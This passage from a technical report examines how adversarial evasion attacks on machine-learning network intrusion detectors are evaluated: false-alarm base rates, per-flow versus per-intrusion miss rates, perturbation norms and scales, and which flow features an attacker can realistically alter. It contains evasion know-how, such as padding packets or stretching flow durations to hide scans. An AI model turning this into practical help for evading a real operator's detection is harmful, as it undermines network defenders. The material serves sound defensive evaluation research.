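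A result at one threshold can also mislead, because the threshold may be a poor choice. On another dataset, Guerra and colleagues lowered the threshold of their detector, Theseus, to 60% of its original value. Its F1 score rose from 0.25 to 0.62, while its FPR rose only from 0.01% to 0.03%. Detection rates at two or three stated FPRs would show how much a result depends on the threshold, and would still be more useful to an operator than an average over thresholds that nobody would use.

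### How many alarms are real

Whether an FPR of 1% is low enough depends on how rare malicious traffic is. Axelsson made this argument using the example of a small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, and grouped the records into 100,000 ten-record events. Two events a day are then intrusive and 99,998 are not.

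At an FPR of 1 in 100,000, the detector raises about one false alarm a day. Even if it catches both intrusions, only about 66% of its alarms are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share is 58%. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day and the share falls to 2%. Axelsson cites research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggesting that most people stop trusting an alarm long before the share falls that low. He concluded that detectors are usually limited by how well they suppress false alarms, rather than by how well they recognise intrusions.

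His figures for intrusions per day were guesses, as he acknowledged, but the formula works for any prevalence π. The share of alarms that are real, or precision, is

precision = π · detection rate / (π · detection rate + (1 − π) · FPR)

Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 99% and an FPR of 1% examines a million flows, of which 1,000 are malicious. An evasion attack then raises the FNR to 90% without changing the benign flows.

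| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious flows flagged | 990 | 100 |
| Benign flows flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Malicious flows missed | 10 | 900 |
| Share of unflagged flows that are benign | 99.999% | 99.91% |

One alarm in eleven is real before the attack, and about one in a hundred afterwards. The number of alarms falls by only 8%, from 10,980 to 10,090, so an operator watching that number might not notice the change. The last row would help even less, because unflagged flows are almost all benign both before and after the attack, as are almost all flows to begin with.

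Precision looks much better on test sets because they contain so many malicious samples. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) includes a recurrent neural network with an FPR of 0.56% and an FNR of 0.19%, which give a precision of 98.9% on a test set that is one-third malicious. If 0.1% of the traffic were malicious, the same error rates would give a precision of 15%. The study also measured a sustained rate of 340 flows per second on its industrial test network. At that rate, an FPR of 0.56% means about 1.9 false alarms a second, or 165,000 a day.

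With so many false alarms, a correct alarm may never reach anyone. Moon and colleagues replayed one detector's alarms in time order with a limit of ten. Earlier alarms filled the queue, so the system discarded both alarms that pointed to the attack, though a higher limit recovered them. An ordinary detection rate would have counted both as successes because the detector had scored them above its threshold.

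### What counts as one miss

So far, this report has counted misses by flow. But an intruder usually needs many flows, and one alarm may be enough to start an investigation. Axelsson called the choice of what to count the "unit of analysis problem" and set it aside by treating every ten audit records as one event.

The same detector can have a high FNR per flow and a low FNR per intrusion. Suppose each intrusion produces 20 flows and the detector misses each flow with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The FNR per flow is 90%, but the probability of missing all 20 flows is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so about 88% of intrusions still set off at least one alarm.

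This is less reassuring than it seems, because a program that flagged 10% of flows at random would catch just as many of these intrusions. False alarms also accumulate across flows. If a harmless session has 20 flows and the FPR is 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%, again assuming independence. Anyone who counts detections per intrusion therefore has to count false alarms per session or a comparable unit.

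Independence is also a doubtful assumption, especially for a universal perturbation, which changes every malicious flow in the same way. Flows from one tool that start out almost identical stay almost identical after the change, so the detector will tend to give them all the same label. In the extreme case, it misses either all 20 flows of an intrusion or none, and an FNR of 90% per flow means that it misses 90% of intrusions entirely.

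An FNR of 90% per flow does not determine how many intrusions escape. Suppose the detector misses every flow in half of all intrusions and misses each flow in the other half independently with probability 80%. About 51% of intrusions then escape entirely. If it instead always caught exactly two of the 20 flows in each intrusion, none would escape. Zhang and colleagues' 90% is also an average over many perturbations, so an intruder who computes one and uses it throughout could do better or worse.

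To measure how many intrusions a detector catches, an evaluation must record which flows belong to which intrusion and count the intrusions. Zhao and Hassan (2026) do this in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* with a campaign detection rate, the share of attack campaigns in which the detector flags at least one malicious event. They introduced it because a detector can score well over all events and still miss every event in a particular campaign.

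Zhao and Hassan also tested evasion against detectors that represent network traffic as a graph, with computers as points and connections as edges. Their attack inserted extra edges chosen to make the malicious ones look normal. In eight combinations of detector and dataset, the detector caught at least some malicious edges before the insertions. Two inserted edges were enough to hide every detected edge in three of the eight, and up to twenty were enough in six. Hiding every detected edge is a demanding standard, but it is the relevant one if a single remaining alarm would expose the campaign.

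Research on provenance graphs has gone further in scoring whole attacks. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that a practical detector should find every attack with few false alarms but need not flag every process or file involved. Their measure, attack detection precision (ADP), is the area under a curve that plots the share of attacks detected against precision. It is 1 when the detector finds every attack without a false alarm.

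On the Cadets dataset, Guerra and colleagues measured an ADP of 0.87 for Velox, a detector that Bilot and Pasquier describe. At its chosen threshold, about 88% of its alarms were correct on average, but its F1 score was 0.007. Together, these figures imply that it detected well under 1% of attack processes, for an FNR above 99%. Velox could often alert an analyst to an attack, but the analyst would still have to find nearly all of the attacker's activity. Guerra and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both kinds of measure, which seems right because an investigator needs more than one alarm.

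ADP has the same weakness as AUROC because it also summarises many thresholds. Moon and colleagues found a model with an ADP of 0.50 that ranked the first sign of one attack 6,754th. An analyst who checked only the top 100 items would have missed that attack. Moon and colleagues suggest reporting, alongside ADP, how many attacks appear within a stated number of alarms.

Counting whole attacks also gives a very small sample. The Cadets dataset contains three attacks in Bilot and Pasquier's evaluation, so one miss lowers the detection rate by 33 percentage points. Counting thousands of flows gives a more precise percentage, but much of that precision is illusory if the flows come from a handful of sessions.

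The unit also affects precision. Moon and colleagues rescored the same set of 994 alarms from the ThreaTrace detector. Seven were on items labelled malicious, a precision of 0.7%. Under a rule that counts an alarm as correct if it is within two links of a malicious item in the graph, precision was 93.8%.

### Pooling flows or averaging over families

Even when researchers count flows, they have to decide how much weight to give each attack family. They can pool all malicious flows, in which case the families with the most flows dominate the detection rate, or they can average the detection rates of the individual families, which gives every family equal weight.

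Under the query attack, the most damaging to it at budgets up to 0.2, Zaro's convolutional network detected 90.9% of malicious flows when all flows were pooled and 84.7% when the rates for the six families were averaged. Zaro attributes the difference to the neural networks' weaker performance on botnet traffic and web attacks, which have few flows. Zaro ran the query attack on 2,253 flows per seed, which fits a limit of 500 flows for each of the four large families, plus 221 botnet flows and 32 web-attack flows. The two small families would then account for 11% of the pooled rate but a third of the family average.

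If weighting explained the whole difference, detection would be about 94% on the large families and 66% on the small ones. The actual contrast may be smaller because the two calculations also select attacks differently. The pooled figure uses the single attack that did the most damage overall, while the family average uses the most damaging attack for each family, which can lower the average but not raise it.

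The choice of average can matter far more than it does here. For attack families left out of training, XGBoost's detection rate is 40% when averaged over families and 70% when weighted by flows. The flow-weighted figure depends on how many flows from each family are in the test set, which Zaro's sampling limits partly determined. The number of flows is also a poor guide to how much a family matters, because a port scan can produce thousands of flows while a more serious intrusion produces a few.

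However, equal weighting makes the average less precise. With only 32 web-attack flows per seed, one more miss lowers that family's detection rate by 3 points and the six-family average by half a point, but it would lower the pooled rate by less than 0.05 points. A table of each family's detection rate and number of flows lets readers calculate either average and see which families have too few flows to support a conclusion.

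## What a perturbation budget means for network traffic

A perturbation budget has three parts: a norm, a radius and a feature scale. If x is the original flow, x′ the altered one and s the function that scales the features, the budget requires

‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ ≤ ε

The norm turns a list of changes into one number, and the radius ε caps that number. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, write the condition as ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where δ is the change, and say that it keeps the change minor. Whether the change is minor depends on the norm and the scale, which the formula doesn't specify. For a flow that lasts 5 milliseconds, ε = 0.04 could allow less than a millisecond of extra duration or almost five seconds.

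### Three norms on one flow

Take the earlier invented connection, with its duration of 2 seconds, 10 forward packets and 1,200 forward bytes. An attacker slows it down and adds some padded packets:

| Feature | Before | After | Change on the 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2.0 s | 4.4 s | 0.020 |
| Forward packets | 10 | 20 | 0.010 |
| Forward bytes | 1,200 | 3,200 | 0.020 |

The L∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.020, and the L2 norm is √(0.020² + 0.010² + 0.020²) = 0.030. The L0 norm counts the features that changed, so it is 3. Bytes per second would also change, from 3,000 to about 1,800. On the 0-to-1 scale that is a change of 0.001, which hardly affects the L2 norm but raises the L0 norm to 4.

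An L∞ budget limits the change to each feature separately, so changing one feature less doesn't allow a larger change to another. An L2 budget limits the combined change across all features. With an L2 budget of 0.030, the attacker could change only duration, adding 3.6 seconds, or change all three features by 0.017 each. An L0 budget limits how many features can change, but not the size of each change. If it allowed one feature to change, the attacker could stretch the flow from 2 seconds to 120.

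One of the attacks in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* makes use of the fact that features share an L2 budget. It estimates how strongly each feature pushes the detector towards "benign" and gives more of the budget to the influential ones. The version that based its weights on only the three most important features worked best overall. Reallocating the budget would have little benefit under L∞, which limits each feature separately.

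If k features change, the two norms are related by

L∞ ≤ L2 ≤ √k · L∞

The L2 norm of a perturbation equals its L∞ norm when only one feature changes, and is √k times as large when k features change by the same amount. With five changeable features, an L∞ limit of 0.04 therefore allows an L2 change of up to 0.04 × √5, or about 0.089. If the attacker could change all 76 features, the same limit would allow an L2 change of up to about 0.35.

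Two sets of experiments use the same five changeable features and the same 0-to-1 scaling, so their budgets can be compared. Zhang and colleagues tested L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.04, while *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* uses L2 budgets from 0.04 to 0.15. An L2 budget of 0.04 is stricter than an L∞ budget of 0.04, because an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each feature by only 0.018. Above 0.089, an L2 budget allows everything that an L∞ budget of 0.04 allows, and more. Between 0.04 and 0.089, each allows some changes that the other forbids, so no L2 budget is exactly equivalent to an L∞ budget. With the largest L2 budget, the attacker could move one feature by 0.15, or all five by 0.067 each.

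The conversion covers only the five features that the attacker changes directly. In the L2 experiments, the program recomputes eight dependent features and then shrinks the whole change to fit the budget, so the dependent features use up some of the budget. Zhang and colleagues include a step in their algorithm that enforces the L∞ limit, but they don't show where the dependent features are recomputed.

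A larger budget also doesn't guarantee a higher error rate when the experiments differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues' customized perturbation reached its 90% FNR with an L2 change of at most 0.067 (0.030 × √5), but it reached 72% in the L2 experiments with a budget of 0.09.

Mixed norms make attacks hard to compare, even within a single study. Zhang and colleagues criticise one earlier study for limiting different attacks by different norms, and another for counting changed features, because neither study shows how the attacks compare at equal strength.

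### From ε to seconds and packets

Under min–max scaling, ε is a fraction of a feature's range in the training data. If durations run from 0 to 120 seconds, ε = 0.01 allows any flow's duration to change by up to 1.2 seconds. Adding 1.2 seconds makes a 100-second flow 1.2% longer, but it is 240 times the length of a 5-millisecond flow. Because a duration can't be negative, the short flow can be lengthened by 1.2 seconds but shortened by at most 5 milliseconds.

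The range depends on two values, the smallest and the largest. Suppose one unusual training flow had 10,000 forward packets and all the others had at most 1,000. That flow would raise the change allowed by ε = 0.01 from 10 packets to 100.

With z-scores, the other common scaling, ε = 0.01 is 1% of a standard deviation, or 0.3 seconds if the standard deviation of the durations is 30 seconds.

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) standardises features by z-score but describes ε = 0.01 as 1% of the normalized feature range. After z-scoring, ε = 0.01 is 1% of a standard deviation. A standard deviation is never more than half the range, so this is at most 0.5% of the range, not 1%. It is 0.25% in the invented example and could be far less for a feature with a few enormous values.

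Raj and colleagues' description therefore makes the change sound larger than it is relative to the range. But their suggestion that such changes might not be noticeable in the raw features is doubtful for short flows, since the 0.3 seconds in the example is 60 times the length of a 5-millisecond flow.

Some of their 30 input features have no meaningful units. The flow identifier and the protocol, for example, are converted to arbitrary integer codes, so changing a flow identifier by 1% of a standard deviation doesn't correspond to any physical amount.

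Zaro uses a scale on which ε limits a ratio. The program replaces each value x with the logarithm of 1 + |x|, keeps the original sign, and then standardises the result. A step of ε multiplies 1 + |x| by

exp(ε · σ)

where σ is the feature's standard deviation on the log scale. Across the 42 features that the attacker may change, the median factor is 1.18 at ε = 0.05, 1.9 at ε = 0.2 and 5.0 at ε = 0.5. These factors imply a typical σ of about 3.2, so one standard deviation on this scale is roughly a factor of 25 in raw units.

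The table applies the three scales to a short flow and a long one. It assumes that duration behaves like Zaro's median feature, and that no flow may exceed 120 seconds.

| Scale and budget | Longest duration from 5 ms | Longest duration from 60 s |
|---|---|---|
| Min–max, ε = 0.01 | 1,205 ms | 61.2 s |
| Z-score with σ = 30 s, ε = 0.01 | 305 ms | 60.3 s |
| Standardised log, ε = 0.05 | 5.9 ms | 71 s |
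| Standardised log, ε = 0.2 | 9.5 ms | 114 s |
| Standardised log, ε = 0.5 | 25 ms | 120 s |

Even the largest log-scale budget allows much less change to the short flow than a min–max budget of 0.01 does, while even the smallest log-scale budget allows more change to the long flow. Which scale allows larger changes therefore depends on which flows the attacker wants to hide. A port scan consists mostly of very short flows, so a min–max budget that looks tiny could allow changes that make them unrecognizable.

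A budget is hard to apply to small counts on any scale because packets come in whole numbers. With Zaro's median factor at ε = 0.05, a flow with one packet could rise to 1.36 packets, which rounds back to one. A flow with three packets could rise to 3.72, which rounds to four and slightly exceeds the budget.

Researchers usually measure ε on the scale of the detector's inputs, which is convenient because the gradient is already on that scale. However, this makes detectors with different preprocessing hard to compare, because the same ε lets the attacker change the traffic by different amounts against each one. Setting the limits in seconds, packets and bytes, then converting them to each detector's scale, would avoid this problem.

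### The imperceptibility argument

Small perturbation budgets come from image research, where a person's judgement supplies the true label and the budget keeps changes too small to alter that judgement. In the best-known example, by Goodfellow and colleagues, each pixel changes by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. A person still sees a panda, but the classifier labels the image a gibbon.

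Zhang and colleagues give a similar reason for stopping at ε = 0.04, saying that it keeps the changes imperceptible "under the normalized feature space". They make the same argument for budgets up to 0.15 in their L2 experiments. But analysts don't normally look at normalized feature vectors. They see durations and byte counts in a flow log, and a port scan is harder to recognise in a row of numbers than a panda is in a photograph. They also usually have no unaltered copy of the log to compare.

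A small distance from the original flow might still be a useful proxy for whether the altered traffic does its job and avoids attention, although it measures neither directly. A flow close to a working attack is more likely to work, and Ennaji and colleagues warn that arbitrary changes to related features may look anomalous or unrealistic. But even a small change can produce an impossible flow, and an attacker who wants to avoid attention should make the flow resemble benign traffic, which may require a large change.

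The two properties can also conflict. When Longari and colleagues altered messages that gradually force a car's signal to a chosen value, the versions that evaded the detector often resembled normal messages so closely that they no longer had the intended effect.

The choice of budget can also become circular. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* justifies its main range partly on the grounds that effective attacks need a large enough budget. It extends the range to 0.45 for the older NSL-KDD dataset "to better demonstrate attack performance". An L2 budget of 0.45 could let an attack change one feature by almost half that feature's range. Because the researchers chose budgets large enough for the attacks to work, the results can help compare attacks but aren't evidence that a small change is enough.

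Distance budgets are still useful for comparing detectors. If two detectors are tested with the same norm, radius, scale and changeable features, the attacker can choose from the same set of altered flows against each, so the comparison is fair even if the radius is arbitrary. Using the result to predict what real attackers could do requires a better justification for the radius.

### What a change costs the attacker

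A more direct approach is to ask what the attacker gives up. Suppose an attacker scans all 65,535 ports of one machine, one at a time, and each probe produces a 5-millisecond flow. The scan takes about five and a half minutes. It takes about ten minutes if each flow becomes 1.9 times as long, and almost 22 hours if each flow gains 1.2 seconds. The attacker could run many probes at once, but that would make the scan more conspicuous in other ways, for example by increasing the number of simultaneous connections.

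Changes of the same size under the budget can also take an attacker very different amounts of time. On the invented min–max scale, ε = 0.01 allows either 1.2 seconds of delay or 1,000 extra bytes. Sending 1,000 bytes over a 10-megabit connection takes 0.8 milliseconds, so the delay adds 1,500 times as much time as the padding.

The direction of a change also matters, although a norm is the same for an increase and a decrease of equal size. Adding packets to a flow is often easy, but removing them may remove part of the attack. An intruder stealing a file can pad the transfer but can't send fewer bytes than the compressed file contains. A denial-of-service attacker can send traffic more slowly but may then need more machines to overwhelm the target.

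In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) develop budgets of this kind for tabular data, meaning records with named columns, such as payments or flows. They argue that attackers may care more about cost than imperceptibility, and that some successful evasions are worth more to an attacker than others. They consider one attacker with a fixed budget, for instance of money, and another who will spend more on an evasion that brings a larger gain.

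For network traffic, a simple cost budget could take the form

cost = Σ cᵢ · |xᵢ′ − xᵢ|

where xᵢ is a feature in raw units and cᵢ is the price of changing it by one unit. Increases and decreases could have different prices, and an infinite price would rule a change out. The sum should include only what the attacker actually does. If it also charged for every rate and average that changes as a result, it would count one delay several times.

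It is hard to decide how much weight to give extra bandwidth or time, because attackers differ. One who has rented thousands of machines cares less about bandwidth than one with a single laptop, and a patient intruder may not mind a 22-hour scan. A budget in these terms doesn't settle the weights, but it puts the assumptions in units that a network operator can dispute, since "at most one extra second per flow" is easier to assess than "at most 0.01".

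A perturbation budget could also require altered traffic to look plausible to a monitoring system. Zaro keeps every altered value within the range of the training data, which is a loose restriction. A stricter test could require altered flows to pass a second detector trained only on benign traffic, but even this would hardly restrict the attacker. At a false positive rate of 1%, Zaro's two detectors of this type caught on average only 10.5% and 4.6% of unaltered malicious flows. Such a test might still catch alterations that push a flow outside the normal pattern.

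### Realistic budgets and stress tests

Zaro treats perturbation budgets up to 0.2 as realistic because they roughly double a typical feature at most, which an attacker who controls the sending rate and packet sizes could plausibly do. A budget of 0.5 serves as a stress test, and Zaro excludes it from the main robustness score.

This is a better justification than imperceptibility because readers can check it against the raw values, though it is still approximate. At ε = 0.2, the median factor is 1.9, but for a quarter of the changeable features the factor is 2.8 or more. At ε = 0.5, a quarter of these features can grow at least thirteenfold.

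The conclusion depends heavily on where the dividing line is set. Under the same query attack, Zaro's convolutional network detected 90.9% of malicious flows at ε = 0.2 and 18.7% at ε = 0.5. Zaro tested no budgets in between, so the results don't show whether the detector would withstand an attacker who could triple a typical feature, which would take an ε of about 0.34.

Raj and colleagues are less consistent about which budgets are realistic. They describe all three budgets they tested (ε = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) as modest changes to timing, sizes or counts that an attacker could plausibly make. But they also call ε = 0.1 aggressive and say it significantly alters flow characteristics. These descriptions could both be right, since a tenth of a standard deviation may be trivial for one feature and enormous for another. Raw values for the main features at each budget would show which description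 fits each feature.

A budget of realistic size can still permit flows that no attacker could produce, because the norm doesn't restrict which features can change together. A budget can also exclude changes that are easy to make. For example, an attacker who is willing to wait could add a minute to every connection, which requires no technical skill but would exceed most published budgets.

### Counting features and queries

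A limit on the number of changed features (an L0 budget) is harder to interpret than it seems because the features in a flow record overlap. Under Zhang and colleagues' formulas, an attacker who stretches a flow changes five features: its duration, its forward, backward and total packets per second, and its bytes per second. Adding forward packets without adding bytes can change six, including the average packet size and the ratio of backward to forward packets. An L0 budget of five would permit the first change and might forbid the second, although both are simple to make.

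Counting only the directly changed features avoids this problem, but the count then depends on which features the researchers treat as directly changed. They also need a separate limit on the size of the changes. L0 budgets make more sense when changing each additional feature requires a separate skill or tool.

A separate limit applies to queries, the number of times the attacker may test an altered flow on the target detector. Zaro's query attack needs up to 168 trial scores per flow with two passes over 42 features, and up to 420 with five passes. Running the two-pass version separately on 1,000 flows could take 168,000 trial scores. The attack also requires the detector's numerical score, which an outsider would rarely see.

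Ennaji and colleagues rate query-based methods as low in practical feasibility, because many queries take time and are easy to notice. They rate attacks that transfer from a substitute model as medium. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the objection to queries is weaker if the attacker owns a copy of the same commercial detector and can test it in private. Still, an FNR obtained with unlimited queries implies a more powerful attacker than one obtained with none, even if ε is the same. A paper on query attacks should therefore state both the query limit and ε.

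### Uses of ε that do not limit total change

In Longari and colleagues' experiments, ε is a setting of the attack algorithm. In two of their methods it is the size of a step, and the attack keeps taking steps until the detector misses the message or the attempts run out. One of these methods multiplies the step by a decay factor ω each time, so the total change to a field can reach

ε + εω + εω² + … = ε / (1 − ω)

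With ω = 0.9, this is ten times ε. In the third method, DeepFool, ε sets how far past the estimated decision boundary the attack aims. ε does not cap the total change in any of the three methods.

Longari and colleagues instead measure the change afterwards. To calculate what they call aggregate perturbation, they take the largest change to any single field in each malicious message, on a 0-to-1 scale, and average it across all of those messages. They report this average next to the detection rate to show how much each attack had to change the messages.

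One detector, a small recurrent network, caught 89% of messages filled with random values. DeepFool lowered this to 29% with an aggregate perturbation of 0.79, so the largest change in a message averaged 79% of the field's possible range. The attack had replaced much of the original content. A step-based method lowered detection only to 66%, but with a perturbation of 0.10. For messages that gradually force a signal to a new value, the step-based method did better on both measures. It lowered detection from 63% to 17% with a perturbation of 0.13, while DeepFool lowered it to 24% with 0.25.

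The average can hide large individual changes. A value of 0.10 could mean that every message changed by 0.10, or that one in ten changed by the maximum amount and the rest stayed the same. The scale can also make a large change look small, because Longari and colleagues divide each field by the largest number its bits can represent. If a signal normally uses only a tenth of that range, a change of 0.05 is half of its normal range.

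Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, use ε for a fraction of a journey. They compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model that reads each flow as text. Their attack moves every malicious flow in a straight line towards μ, the average benign flow in the training data:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ

At ε = 0 the flow is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it has the average benign value for each of the 23 changeable features. Six categorical features, such as the protocol, stay fixed, and the program corrects impossible values such as fractional packet counts.

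Here the perturbation moves each flow a fraction ε of the way to the average benign flow, so unusual flows move furthest. With ε = 0.2, if the average benign flow lasted 15 seconds, a 5-millisecond flow would grow to about 3 seconds, 600 times its original length. The average may also represent benign traffic poorly. If the traffic mixes very short lookups with long downloads, hardly any real flow might have the average duration.

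This ε also sets the exact size of the change, whereas a budget sets an upper limit. An attacker with a larger budget can always use a smaller change, so the best possible attack never becomes weaker as the budget grows. Atif and Ali's attack always applies the full ε, so it can become weaker as ε grows. XGBoost's F1 score fell to 0.62 at ε = 0.2 and then rose to 0.82 at ε = 0.4, because the larger change moved the flows to a region where the detector recognised them better.

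At ε = 1, all 15,000 altered flows became the same row. XGBoost's F1 score was zero and RoBERTa's was 0.996, but each score reflects a single decision about malicious traffic, repeated 15,000 times. Atif and Ali therefore draw conclusions only from ε values up to 0.7, where 8,349 distinct rows remain. Many of those rows may still be close to one another, because at ε = 0.7, before any corrections, the difference between two flows in each changeable feature is only 30% of its original size.

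## Which features can change, and which combinations are valid

Researchers add constraints to exclude flows that fit the budget but cannot exist, such as one with half a packet, or one whose average packet is larger than its largest. The altered flows that fit the budget and obey the constraints form the feasible set:

F(x) = { x′ : ‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ ≤ ε and x′ ∈ C(x) }

C(x) contains every flow that obeys the constraints. It depends on the original flow x because some features must keep their original values. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) defines the same set as the overlap between a ball around the original input and a "constraint theory", a list of logical rules. An attacker can evade the detector on x if the detector labels at least one member of F(x) "benign".

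Each extra constraint can only remove members from F(x), so a perfect attacker never gains from one. Real attacks search imperfectly, and their measured success sometimes rises when researchers add a constraint.

### Kinds of constraint

| Kind | Example | Usual way to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The attacker doesn't set the size of the server's replies | Keep the original value |
| Range | A duration can't be negative | Move the value to the nearest allowed one |
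| Whole numbers and categories | A flow has 3 packets or 4, and uses TCP or UDP | Round, or choose one category |
| Dependence on the protocol | Only TCP flows have TCP flags | Set the flags to zero in other flows |
| Ordering | Minimum ≤ mean ≤ maximum packet size | Sort the three values |
| Arithmetic identity | Bytes per second = bytes / duration | Recompute the dependent feature |

TCP and UDP are the two main protocols for carrying data between programs. Detectors usually receive the protocol as several 0-or-1 features, exactly one of which is 1. FGSM changes these features as if they were continuous, so it can produce a flow that is 0.9 TCP and 0.1 UDP.

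The allowed range often comes from the training data, so it may exclude flows an attacker could send, such as one longer than any recorded there. If an attack pushes the minimum packet size above the mean, sorting restores the order by swapping the two values, but the new mean may no longer equal the byte total divided by the number of packets.

*Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection* (Vitorino, 2023) separates constraints on one feature from constraints between features. Its example is Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. In one such flow, the gaps between packets range from 20 to 30 seconds. An altered flow with a minimum gap of 26 seconds and a maximum of 24 is impossible, although each number is plausible by itself. A flow with gaps from 18 to 32 seconds is possible, but it fails as an attack if the server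 closes connections after 30 seconds of silence.

### One flow with a new duration

Take the invented connection again, with 10 forward packets, 8 backward packets and 6,000 bytes in 2 seconds. At ε = 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale, the attacker may add 2.4 seconds. If the packets stay the same, the new duration determines several other features:

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2.0 s | 4.4 s |
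| Forward packets per second | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Backward packets per second | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| All packets per second | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| Bytes per second | 3,000 | 1,364 |
| Average gap between packets | 0.118 s | 0.259 s |

The last row follows because 18 packets have 17 gaps between them, and those gaps add up to the duration. The average packet size stays at 333 bytes because neither the number of packets nor the number of bytes has changed.

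Unconstrained FGSM would almost never produce this flow, because it would change bytes per second by the full budget of 20,000, up or down, while the correct change is a fall of 1,636 (0.0016 on the scaled axis). If FGSM raised both features, the altered record would show 23,000 bytes per second for 4.4 seconds, or about 17 times as many bytes as the flow contains.

Such identities also make the feasible set curved. The midpoint of the two valid flows in the table has a duration of 3.2 seconds and a rate of 2,182 bytes per second, but it is invalid because 6,000 bytes in 3.2 seconds is 1,875 bytes per second. This matters when a program recomputes the dependent features and then shrinks the whole change to fit an L2 budget, as in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*. Shrinking can break the identities again unless the program recomputes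 those features afterwards.

### Five free features and eight recalculated ones

Zhang and colleagues divide their 76 features into three groups. The attack may change five of them freely, within the range found in the dataset:

- forward packets
- backward packets
- forward bytes
- backward bytes
- duration

The program recalculates eight other features from these five. The eight are the four rates in the table above, the average packet size overall and in each direction, and the ratio of backward to forward packets, rounded down to a whole number. The remaining 63 features keep their original values.

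A universal perturbation can make the same change to every flow only in the five free features. Adding 2.4 seconds lowers the invented flow's rate by 1,636 bytes per second, but lowers the rate of a 20-second flow with the same number of bytes by only 32.

Zhang and colleagues also ran FGSM and BIM without the constraints, and report that adding them reduced BIM's performance by over 50%. They attribute the drop to the smaller number of modifiable features. But the unconstrained runs removed both the five-feature limit and the recalculation, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

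Part of the loss may also come from a weaker search. As they describe the algorithm, FGSM computes the gradient for each input feature and a mask then restricts the step to the five free ones. But a longer duration d also changes the rates r₁, r₂ and so on, so its full effect on the loss is

dJ/dd = ∂J/∂d + Σ (∂J/∂rⱼ) · (∂rⱼ/∂d)

The masked step uses only the first term, so it ignores how changing a flow's duration affects its packet rate. If lengthening the flow would make its packet rate look benign, the attack could still move the duration the wrong way. An attack that followed the gradient through the eight formulas would search the same feasible set more effectively, so the measured loss may overstate the protection the constraints provide.

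The scheme also seems to leave out some dependencies. CICFlowMeter normally records the gaps between packets, and *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mean, standard deviation and maximum gap all come from the same packet intervals. None of these is among the eight recalculated features. If they are among the 63 fixed ones, stretching the invented flow to 4.4 seconds would leave its mean gap at 0.118 seconds, which implies a duration of 2 seconds.

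### Who controls the replies

Two of the five free features describe packets the server sends back, and six of the eight recalculated features depend on them. Zhang and colleagues justify their choice of free features by listing attacker actions such as padding or splitting packets, injecting extra traffic and changing the timing. These actions directly affect only the packets the attacker sends.

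In a port scan or a password-guessing attack, the victim's machine produces the replies. An attacker can influence them, for example by requesting a larger page, but can't set their packet and byte counts independently to any value within the budget. The assumption is more reasonable when the attacker controls both ends of the connection. For example, when an infected computer contacts the attacker's server, the attacker can pad the server's replies at will.

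Zaro instead lets the attacker change 42 features, including forward packet counts and sizes, timing, duration and some totals for the whole flow. TCP flags, protocol fields, initial window sizes and features of the server's replies stay fixed. This gives the attacker slightly too much control, as Zaro acknowledges, because statistics such as the packet length over the whole flow depend partly on the replies. The limits may be too strict for other features, since an attacker who builds packets by hand can choose the flags and the window size.

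The choice of which features can change could affect the results considerably. Zaro's random forest still detected 99.8% of malicious flows under the query attack at ε = 0.5. Zaro suggests that many of the model's decisions may depend on reply and flag features that the attack could not change, but did not test this explanation. If it is right, an attacker who could alter the replies might evade the same model much more often.

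Kumar and colleagues choose the changeable features by a statistical rule instead. They calculate the correlation between every pair of features, group the strongly correlated ones, and let the attack alter only the features outside the groups. This left 16 changeable features on UNSW-NB15 and 30 on CIC-IDS2017. The method needs no expert, but it doesn't take into account who sends the packets. For example, they describe the size of the smallest packet in the server's replies as a relatively independent feature.

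Two features can have a low correlation and still constrain each other. The smallest packet size in a flow may be a poor predictor of the average, but it can never exceed it. Kumar and colleagues accept that changing a minimum can affect the mean, but argue that the dependence is weak enough for their purposes. That may keep most altered flows close to realistic ones, though confirming it would require checking each flow.

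### Evasions that contradict themselves

Espindola and colleagues measured how often successful evasions break such rules. Their neural detector takes 49 features from each UNSW-NB15 record, 24 describing timing and 25 describing volume. They used FGSM and PGD to attack the 4,788 denial-of-service records that the detector initially caught, at 14 budgets from ε = 0.00001 to 0.1. In separate runs, the attacks could change only timing features, only volume features, or both ("mixed"). The researchers did not constrain the attacks to follow the rules, but checked the altered records afterwards.

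There are eight checks:

- Three require two copies of the same byte total to agree, for the whole flow and for each direction.
- One requires the variance of the packet lengths to equal their standard deviation squared.
- Three require the minimum, mean and maximum packet length to be in order, again for the whole flow and for each direction.
- One applies to flows without any reply packets, and requires 13 statistics about replies to be zero.

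The checks allow a small tolerance for rounding. All the unaltered records passed every check that applied to them. The table gives the results at ε = 0.1, and its last column counts only evasions that broke no check.

| Features changed | Attack | ASR | Successes that break a check | ASR counting only the rest |
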